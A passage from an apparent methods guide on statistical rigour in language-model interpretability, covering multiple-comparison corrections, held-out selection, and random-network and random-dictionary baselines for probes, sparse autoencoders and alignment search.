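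Description length meets part of Pimentel and colleagues' call for a measure of ease of extraction, and it doesn't require researchers to search for a probe of the right size. But it depends on the type of probe that Alice and Bob agree on, since a regularity that is simple for one type of probe may be complicated for another. Any regularity can also shorten the code, whatever its source, so a probe that detects only question length could still give a short code for the correctness labels.

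## Picking the strongest signal out of many

Researchers often score every layer, neuron or direction in a model and report only the best one. Each score depends partly on chance, so the highest score tends to exaggerate how closely that candidate tracks the truth. An ordinary permutation test then overstates the evidence, because it is valid only if the researcher picked the signal in advance.

### How well noise can score

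Take 100 true and 100 false statements, and a signal that has nothing to do with the truth. Its AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((100 + 100 + 1) / (12 × 100 × 100)) ≈ 0.041.

A single noise signal has less than a 1% chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.6, but among 1,000 independent noise signals, at least one almost certainly will. The best of the 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.041, that gives an AUROC of about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.041 ≈ 0.63.

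Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017), an explainer for brain-imaging researchers, derives the formula behind this. If one noise signal scores at most t with probability F(t), then V independent ones all score at most t with probability F(t)^V. The table applies this formula to searches of different sizes.

| Noise signals searched | Average best AUROC, 100 true and 100 false | Level the best exceeds 5% of the time | Average best AUROC, 1,000 true and 1,000 false |
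|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

In a search of 10,000 signals, using ten times as many statements reduces the effect of luck about as much as searching only 10 signals. Researchers who accept either high or low scores as a sign of truth in effect double the number of candidates. With 1,000 signals and 200 statements, that raises the average best AUROC to about 0.64. Real candidates usually overlap because neighbouring layers contain similar activations, so the best noise score is lower than the values in the table.

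Luck can also hide a real signal. Suppose one of the 1,000 signals has a true AUROC of 0.60 and the other 999 are noise. On 200 statements, a noise signal would have the highest measured AUROC about four times in five.

### The dead salmon

The classic demonstration comes from brain imaging. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in activity during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

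Bennett and colleagues tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001, so about eight would pass by chance. Sixteen passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Neighbouring voxels have correlated signals, so clusters are unsurprising in such data. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

A strict threshold does not by itself correct for the number of tests. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues note that brain researchers used the same cutoffs for scans of 15,000 and 45,000 voxels, although the larger scan has three times as many chances of a false positive. They cite simulations of pure noise in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum cluster size of ten voxels almost always produced "active" clusters.

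*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. It runs 300 film-review sentences through the model and tests whether the main components of each layer's activations correlate with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, but they were weak, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. That correction would not remove the high accuracy of probes on random networks, which has a different cause.

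### Choosing on one set and testing on another

The most direct remedy is to separate the search from the test:

1. Split the cases into two parts, keeping related cases together.
2. Score every candidate on the first part. Pick the best one and fix its direction, its threshold and any other setting.
3. Score only that candidate on the second part and report the result.

The best of 1,000 noise signals would then average 0.5 on the second part. The method also gives a fair estimate of how strong a real signal is, as long as the researcher does not return to step 2 after seeing the second score. Its drawback is that each part contains only some of the cases.

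Researchers have to split their data before they search it for the strongest signal. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrate the problem with searching first. They used brain scans to predict which of two tasks people were doing and what kind of object they were looking at. They selected the voxels that differed between conditions in the whole dataset, including the half they later used for testing. They then trained a classifier on the other half. Its test accuracy was above 90% for both the task and the object.

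The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. It had selected voxels that happened to show the same pattern in both halves of the data, so the test half was no longer independent. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the flawed analysis had made a spurious task effect look as strong as a real object effect. With the corrected selection, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object stayed at about 75%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

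This mistake was common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found it in 57 of them (42%). They don't conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or affected only a side result.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much a real signal can shrink. Robbani tested whether demographic groups with similar opinions also have similar activations in Mistral-7B, an open language model. For every pair of groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 and Republicans over 65, Robbani measured the distance between their answers in Pew Research Center surveys and the distance between the model's activations for prompts describing them. The score is the rank correlation ρ between the two sets of distances, computed separately for each of the model's 1,024 attention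 heads, the parts of its layers that carry information from one token to another.

For groups defined by age and party, the best head's score fell from 0.74 to 0.59–0.63 in held-out tests. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to 0.21–0.32. Each range covers two tests. In one, Robbani chose the head using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth. In the other, Robbani chose the head using half the groups and scored it on the other half. The second is the stricter test of whether the result extends to new groups, because the first uses the same groups and survey answers for both choosing and scoring.

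Repeating the split also shows whether the search keeps picking the same head. For religion and party, it picked one head in 87 of 200 random splits, far more often than the 1 in 1,024 expected from a random choice. For race and religion, the chosen head changed so often that the result gives little evidence about which head matters.

### Repeating the search inside every shuffle

A second remedy uses all the cases for both the search and the test:

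1. Run the full search on the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels, run the full search again, and record the best score, whichever candidate it belongs to.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Compute the p-value as in an ordinary permutation test, counting the shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real best.

If the researchers chose among layers, prompts, types of probe and thresholds, the search in step 2 must include all of these. The test then compares the best real result with the best result that the same search finds in noise. Statisticians call this the maximum-statistic method, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a standard introduction.

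The method also works when candidates overlap. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, shuffles complete images, which preserves the relationships between their parts. Researchers can do this for a language model by giving every layer the same shuffled labels. If two layers are nearly identical, they score alike in every shuffle, so including both barely raises the best score expected by chance.

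Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each of 29 layers, the method finds the main direction along which the activations of the two sentences differ, then uses it to classify sentences from other pairs. Vicidomini repeated the scan of all the layers 200 times, each time randomly swapping the "true" and "false" labels within pairs.

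On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.938. Across 200 shuffles, the best layer averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in only 5% of them. No shuffle matched the real result, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005. Picking the best layer raised the shuffled average above the 0.5 expected by chance, but by far too little to explain the real result.

A harder set of 250 pairs, which mixed obscure facts with popular misconceptions, gave an AUROC of only 0.638. Vicidomini again found that no shuffle scored as high. On the 45 pairs, the same score would have been within the normal range for shuffled labels. Judging an AUROC from a search therefore requires knowing how many candidates and how many cases there were.

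Robbani shuffled the groups repeatedly and recorded the highest correlation among 1,024 heads each time. The cutoff for the top 5% of these correlations was 0.34–0.46, depending on the type of group. With the real groups, the best head exceeded the cutoff for all six types. Race and religion had the weakest result, with a p-value of 0.0155. The test supports a link there, but the held-out scores are a better estimate of its size.

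The p-value depends on how many options the shuffled search can choose from. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined 192 attention heads of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Four heads had stood out in experiments that switched heads off, and all four were among the 38 heads with the highest scores for copying text. The probability of this by chance is 0.0013. When the shuffled search could also choose among three kinds of score and three cutoffs, the probability rose tenfold to 0.0133, which is still low. The choice of cutoff made a large difference, since only one of the four heads was in the top 15, which has a 28% probability by chance.

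### Correcting the p-values

Researchers who already have a p-value for each signal can adjust the threshold instead. The simplest adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 signals and an overall threshold of 0.05, each signal needs a p-value below 0.00005. With 100 true and 100 false statements, a signal needs an AUROC of about 0.66 to get below that.

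The correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive. Bennett and colleagues point out that it is valid for correlated tests but too strict, so it discards real effects. It also requires many more shuffles, because a permutation test needs at least 19,999 to reach a p-value of 0.00005, while the maximum-statistic method can reach 0.05 with 19.

When researchers want a list of promising candidates and can accept a few mistakes, they can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the candidates they keep. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/m, where q is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. It keeps that candidate and all those before it.

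*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a different method, knockoffs, to find SAE latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The method creates an artificial counterpart for each latent. The counterparts have the same correlations with one another as the real latents, but add no information about the labels. A latent with no link of its own to the labels is as likely to score below its counterpart as above it, so the number of latents that score below their counterparts gives an estimate of how many score above them by luck.

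Of 512 latents, 129 passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%, which would mean about 13 false positives. Keeping to that rate requires an accurate model of the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian, which fits SAE latents only roughly because they are zero most of the time. The test may also have missed weaker links in the other 75% of latents, so it doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that they carry no relevant signal.

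None of these corrections makes the winning score itself accurate. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and did not respond to a third. They located the region by comparing A with the third condition, properly correcting for multiple tests. When they compared A with B in the same data, they found a "significant" difference in 20 of 100 simulations instead of the expected 5. This happened because voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be included if random noise had raised their readings for A.

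### When the null searches less than the researchers

An unreviewed project from August 2026 shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Two of its methods for extracting facts from Qwen2.5-1.5B appeared to work until the researchers gave the null baseline the same number of attempts.

In the first, the researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents and looked for ones that respond to a particular category, such as people. They found 41 that identified their category with at least 90% precision in held-out text. But 23 random directions passed the same test, and so did 5 latents after the researchers shuffled the labels. They then required each latent to beat the best of 24,576 random directions, and none did. The new test also removed a component shared by all the categories and required a clear margin over competing categories, so the larger set of random directions may not explain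 the whole drop. The result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the typical latent had only about eight usable activations.

The second method was a search for single neurons that promote programming idioms. For all 13 idioms, the best neurons beat 500 random directions, none of which scored at all. But those neurons had been picked from about 396,000. Compared with the best of an equally large number of random directions, they did only 0.7 to 1.8 times as well.

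A third method did better. It learned a mathematical rule for each type of relation, such as one that predicts a person's native language from the activations for that person, and accepted a prediction only if other facts in a database supported it. But truth-blind guesses could pass this check too. Answering "French" for everyone passed 63 times, and 88.9% of those answers were correct. The researchers therefore excluded very common answers and tried again with 62,000 subjects. The method produced 696 facts, compared with 32 when they mismatched the subjects and 1 when they used a random direction.

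That is good evidence of a link, but weaker evidence of accuracy. Outside sources covered only 107 of the 400 facts the researchers sampled, and 90.7% of those 107 were correct. The researchers were aiming for 1,000 new facts with 95% accuracy.

### Reading the inputs that activate a unit most

Researchers also search through inputs. To work out what a neuron represents, they often collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. The ten strongest examples from 200,000 sentences are highly selected, and nearly any selection rule might produce a pattern.

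In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT's final layer, which represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each coordinate as a neuron. For each randomly chosen neuron and each random direction, they took the ten highest-scoring sentences. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set without knowing whether its sentences were random or high-scoring.

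| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for 25 neurons | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top sentences for 33 random directions | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| 29 random sets | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The patterns were mostly real, since annotators agreed on them far more often for the top sentences than for random ones. But finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning, because random directions produced patterns just as often. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate advantage for neurons. A single annotator is not enough, since at least one of the two found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (bottom row).

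Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours, so they tend to have something in common even if the direction itself has no consistent meaning. In support of this, the top sentences for neurons with a pattern resembled one another, as close neighbours do, more than the top sentences for neurons without a pattern.

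The patterns also changed with the source of the text. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

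BERT may still have meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often 915 common tokens appeared as a neuron's activation rose from low to high. Within a single collection of text, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. Counting across the whole range of activations and several sources of text can therefore reveal links that don't show up in the ten strongest examples.

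### Measuring a latent where it fires hardest

Using the input that most strongly activates an SAE latent can distort measurements of how much the latent matters, as well as interpretations of what it represents. Researchers usually measure a latent's importance by removing its contribution from the activations and checking how much the model's next-token prediction changes. A latent is active on many tokens, so they have to choose where to remove it. They usually choose the token where it is most active, though papers rarely report this choice.

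Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that the token where a latent is most active depends on the SAE. Two SAEs can contain nearly the same latent and still differ on which token that is. Comparing the SAEs then means measuring the latent in different places, and any difference in the result looks like a difference between the SAEs.

To test this, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point, so that each latent had a counterpart in the other five. The SAEs differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Across 240 latents and all 15 pairs of SAEs, the two SAEs in a pair picked the same token 13.9% of the time. Random picks among the tokens where the latent was active would match 3.5% of the time. The choices were therefore far from arbitrary, but two SAEs would still be compared on different tokens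 six times out of seven.

More text made the problem worse because there were more tokens to choose from. Agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the evaluation text grew sixteenfold. Agreement was higher for the SAEs Google released for the same model, at 30–48% of matched latents and about 60% of those that were almost identical.

Noël then measured how much of the variance comes from SAEs differing in which latents have large effects. Noël did this twice for the same latents, first at each SAE's own preferred tokens and then at tokens where the latent was active in all six SAEs.

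| Share of variance from this disagreement | Each SAE's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 93 latents | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 53 latents | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between SAEs therefore came from the choice of token. The 0.0% means an amount too small to detect, since the method rounds negative estimates up to zero. A second way of choosing shared tokens left the first result unchanged but gave 6.3% instead of 2.4% for Gemma-3-1B, so the size of the improvement there is less certain. An earlier version of the work measured only at each SAE's own tokens and concluded that a latent's importance was not a property of the latent, but Noël withdrew that conclusion.

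Comparing SAEs on the same tokens is fair, but a single token is still a poor summary of a latent. Differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance, more than the latents, the SAEs and their disagreement combined. The latent's activation strength and the token's position in the text explained almost none of this variation. The shared-token results cover only latents that were active on the same tokens in all six SAEs, which were 55% of those tested in the larger model and 35% in the smaller one. The excluded latents had the most variable locations, so the usual method probably distorts their measurements even more.

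## Untrained networks and random directions

A signal can hold up in a fair search without depending on anything the model learned. Researchers check for this by replacing part of the trained system with something random and repeating the whole analysis. The part they replace determines what they can conclude.

| What becomes random | What stays the same | What a higher score for the original suggests |
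|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The network's design, the text and the labels | Training contributed something |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The vectors that represent tokens at the input | Later layers added something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | That block contributed something |
| The order of the weights within each matrix | The exact set of weight values | The arrangement of the weights matters, not just their size |
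| The orientation of the activations | All distances and angles between activation vectors | The result depends on particular neurons |
| The direction of a probe, or all the directions in an SAE | The trained network and its activations | The learned directions matter |

Some of these baselines cannot test some methods. For example, a random rotation cannot test a linear probe. The rotation multiplies every activation vector h by the same matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. If a probe w gives the score w·h, then the probe Qw gives the same score on the rotated activations, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. Retraining a linear probe after the rotation should therefore give the same result, whatever the network has learned. A random rotation can test a claim about a single neuron, because each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.

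*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing a model with copies saved earlier in its training to see what the later training added.

### Why an untrained network is not empty

A network with random weights still gives each token its own vector. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, or 0.036 for BERT's 768 dimensions, so the vectors for BERT's tokens are nearly perpendicular and a probe can easily tell them apart. Random layers degrade this information but don't erase it, because multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between vectors, and each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

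That is enough to detect sentiment. Suppose a probe reads the average of a sentence's n token embeddings, e₁ to eₙ. Its score is

w·h = (1/n) × (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·eₙ),

so each word adds its own amount to the score. Training the probe on labelled reviews can give "superb" a positive amount and "dull" a negative one. The probe is then a word-counting classifier, even though its input comes from inside a network.

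*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. It works like a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The score being compared can be a probe's accuracy or the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of changing the input.

The sentiment probes on BERT failed this test at every layer. The paper applies it to two more tasks, again with 100 random networks each. For parts of speech, probes on BERT did best in the middle layers, and only those layers beat the random networks. Even those layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the identity of each token.

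The other task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. This time the experimenters kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. That figure is high partly because the random networks' scores varied very little, so it shows that the difference is reliable but not necessarily large.

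Training also shaped the embeddings, so this version of the test measures only what the later blocks add and would miss geography that the model learned in the embeddings. Randomising everything would instead credit the later layers with information that is in the embeddings.

A model may have learned something about a property even if the probe fails the test. When individual words nearly determine the label, a random network can do so well that the trained one has little room to do better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a useful contrast would be a property that a linear probe cannot read from the tokens.

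### How a sparse autoencoder works

Random baselines have been especially important for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose results are hard to check because nobody knows which concepts a network really uses. The idea behind SAEs is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and using only a few of them at a time. An SAE tries to find these directions in two steps:

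1. The encoder computes the latents, z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), where x is an activation vector and f sets most of the latents to zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each latent adds its own direction, a column of W_dec, in proportion to its strength.

Standard training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises using many latents. A popular variant, TopK, instead keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

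The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the decoder determines what that latent contributes to the reconstruction. Either can be random while the other is trained.

Researchers usually judge the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one no better than the average activation vector. They judge the latents by automated interpretability, in which a language model describes what the texts that most activate a latent have in common. A model then uses that description to predict where else the latent is active, and more accurate predictions give a higher score.

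### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these measures can tell a trained network from a random one. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using several versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the same model before any training;
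- a model with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix, either with or without the trained embeddings;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and then judged which highlighted tokens activated them. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often much lower for the control.

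The control suggests that the random networks did well because they had consistent word identities. These networks were untrained, so consistent word identities were enough for a good score. The control had trained weights but no consistent word identities, and it did not score well.

Examples from the random networks fit this explanation. In layer 20 of a fully random model, one latent was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have only that spelling in common.

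Heap and colleagues found a measure that does distinguish trained networks from random ones. They calculated the share p_t of a latent's total activation that falls on each distinct token t, then the entropy −Σ p_t log p_t. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has zero entropy, while one that responds equally to many tokens has high entropy. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models.

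The trained models and the control both had high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't distinguish them. Unlike the control, the trained models had some latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. An average interpretability score obscures these latents because it combines them with the many that respond to single words.

Automated interpretability scores also did not reflect differences in quality between SAEs. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only four active latents per token. These SAEs had clearly worse reconstructions than the standard ones but similar interpretability scores.

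One reason to expect an SAE to find structure in a random network is that a random layer can pass on any sparse structure in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions are now the columns of WD, but the same few entries of z are active.

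Random layers may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise into a small random network, the outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely as those from structured inputs. They did not determine which explanation matters more in language models.

Their result does not hold for all data. They cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random ones. They suggest that concepts in language tend to be rare, so the sparse structure of text matches its meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

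### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

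When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK found 43% of the directions, while the other three designs found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

They then trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with three baselines:

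- **Random decoder.** The decoder directions are random and fixed, but the encoder is trained.
- **Nearly random decoder.** The decoder directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Random encoder.** The encoder directions are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

One of their tests, sparse probing, picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and measures how accurately that latent classifies them. Random guessing scores 0.5. Another test, causal editing, copies some latent values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often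 the others stay the same.

The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

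Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on all three. The random decoder came closest on probing but scored far lower on editing. The nearly random decoder matched the trained SAE on editing and came close on interpretability, but did worse on probing.

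The nearly random decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point r and still move a long way towards a useful direction f. If r and f are perpendicular, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these decoder directions have almost no chance of matching an arbitrary concept exactly, but this doesn't rule out a substantial partial match.

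The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for interpretability. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines have trained encoders. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Automated interpretability therefore did distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, although constraining the decoder barely changed the scores.

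The causal editing results are hard to interpret because a useless SAE can score almost 0.5. An edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts intact, so it gets full marks on one half of the test and zero on the other. On Llama-3-8B, one random-decoder SAE had an explained variance of 0 and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527. Because this range is so narrow, a close match between trained and random SAEs means little.

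Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance than the baseline in all 30 comparisons. It also scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines were equally good. The trained SAEs were usually better, but often by too little to support the claim that their latents are the model's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

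They also found that frozen TopK SAEs came close to trained ones on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. That doesn't follow, because if these tests cannot show whether an SAE has found the right directions, they cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

The strength of a random baseline also depends on how researchers draw its directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction drawn uniformly is unlikely to line up with the most variable ones. Drawing directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations raised the random decoder's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 but lowered the random encoder's from 0.475 to 0.112. For a fair comparison, researchers should try both sampling methods and report the stronger baseline.

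### When a random dictionary works just as well

A finding can be true even when a trained dictionary does no better than a random one. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied how further training changes the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct ones.

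The study used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find which latents in layer 14 were active together with which latents in layer 22 across 500 texts. It kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each version of the model. The overlap between two versions is the number of pairs they share divided by the number found in either. To see how much the overlap varies between training runs, the study compared six reinforcement-learning runs with one another. It also repeated the analysis with 32,768 random directions in place of the trained encoder, keeping the number of active latents about the same.

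| Overlap | Trained SAE | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Between reinforcement-learning runs, mean ± standard deviation | 0.963 ± 0.002 | 0.880 ± 0.003 |
| Original model and SFT model | 0.937 | 0.840 |
| Original model and reinforcement-learning model | 0.962 | 0.880 |

The SFT model differed from the original by far more than the reinforcement-learning runs differed from one another. The gap was 15.9 standard deviations with the trained SAE and 16.4 with random directions. Neither the SAE nor the random directions detected a change from reinforcement learning.

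The simplest explanation is that SFT moved the activations themselves, so the change was detectable even with random directions. The detection is real, but it doesn't depend on the SAE's learned directions, so it isn't evidence that they are meaningful. Chen and colleagues needed the trained SAE only to describe what had changed. For instance, most of the lost connections led to one latent that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. They tried only one set of random directions, so other sets might do better or worse.

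The standard deviations describe the size of the gap but do not give a p-value, because the comparisons between runs reuse the same few runs. Chen and colleagues prove that repeating a training recipe k times cannot support a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect, if the original model counts as one more run under the null hypothesis. With four SFT runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/5. Chen and colleagues later completed 20 runs, which lowers the limit to 1/21. All 20 differed from the original by more than they differed from one another.

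In the reinforcement-learning model, a few latents in layer 22 received a large share of the total connection strength. The original model had the same concentration, with the top 1% of active latents receiving 42.7% of the total, so this pattern is not evidence of an effect of the training.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal alignment methods test a stronger claim than probes or SAEs do, that parts of a network play the same roles as the variables in a simple algorithm. In the best-known example, the network judges whether one sentence implies another. "She owns a dog" implies "she owns an animal", but negation reverses the direction, so "she doesn't own an animal" implies "she doesn't own a dog". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether a negation is present and another for how the two key words are related.

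Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for such variables:

1. Learn a rotation of one layer's activations, so that one group of the new coordinates stands for negation and another for the word relation.
2. Run the network on two examples and copy the coordinates for one variable, such as negation, from the second example into the first.
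3. Undo the rotation, run the remaining layers and check whether the answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. DAS learns the rotation by training on these predicted answers, so a flexible enough search might produce a match where none exists.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they call reasonable, a method allowed to use any mapping, not just a rotation, can match any neural network to any algorithm. Roughly, if different inputs produce different activations, a powerful enough mapping can identify the input from its activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. A perfect match would then give no information about the network.

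Restricting the method to linear mappings such as rotations avoids this, but assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that use clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Even a rotation can find some spurious structure. In the original DAS study, small random networks stayed near chance on a simple equality test, but accuracy reached 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. Geiger and colleagues did not run this check on their main result, about BERT and negation.

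*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a 2026 replication, tested DAS on a trained BERT and on one with entirely random weights. On the trained network, DAS used 256 of the 768 dimensions at layer 9, and its best accuracy over three runs was 0.952. It reached only 0.393 on the random network. The replication also randomised the trained network step by step, starting from the output.

| Parts with random weights | Interchange intervention accuracy |
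|---|---|
| None | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.350 |
| Everything | 0.339 |

DAS therefore depended on the trained weights, but the random network may have been an easy baseline to beat. With layer 11 randomized, the network's F1 score fell to 0.333, the average across two equally common labels for a classifier that always gives the same answer. If the network's answer hardly ever changes, no rotation can produce the predicted answers, even if the method is prone to spurious matches.

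Two other tests avoid this problem because they keep the trained network and change the algorithm. Accuracy was 0.507 when the replication shuffled the answers DAS was supposed to produce, and 0.503 when it replaced the algorithm's variables with random ones. Both are at chance, so the rotation was not flexible enough to fit arbitrary targets on this task. The replication did not test a wrong but plausible algorithm, which would be harder to tell apart from the right one.

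## What the text and the outputs already reveal

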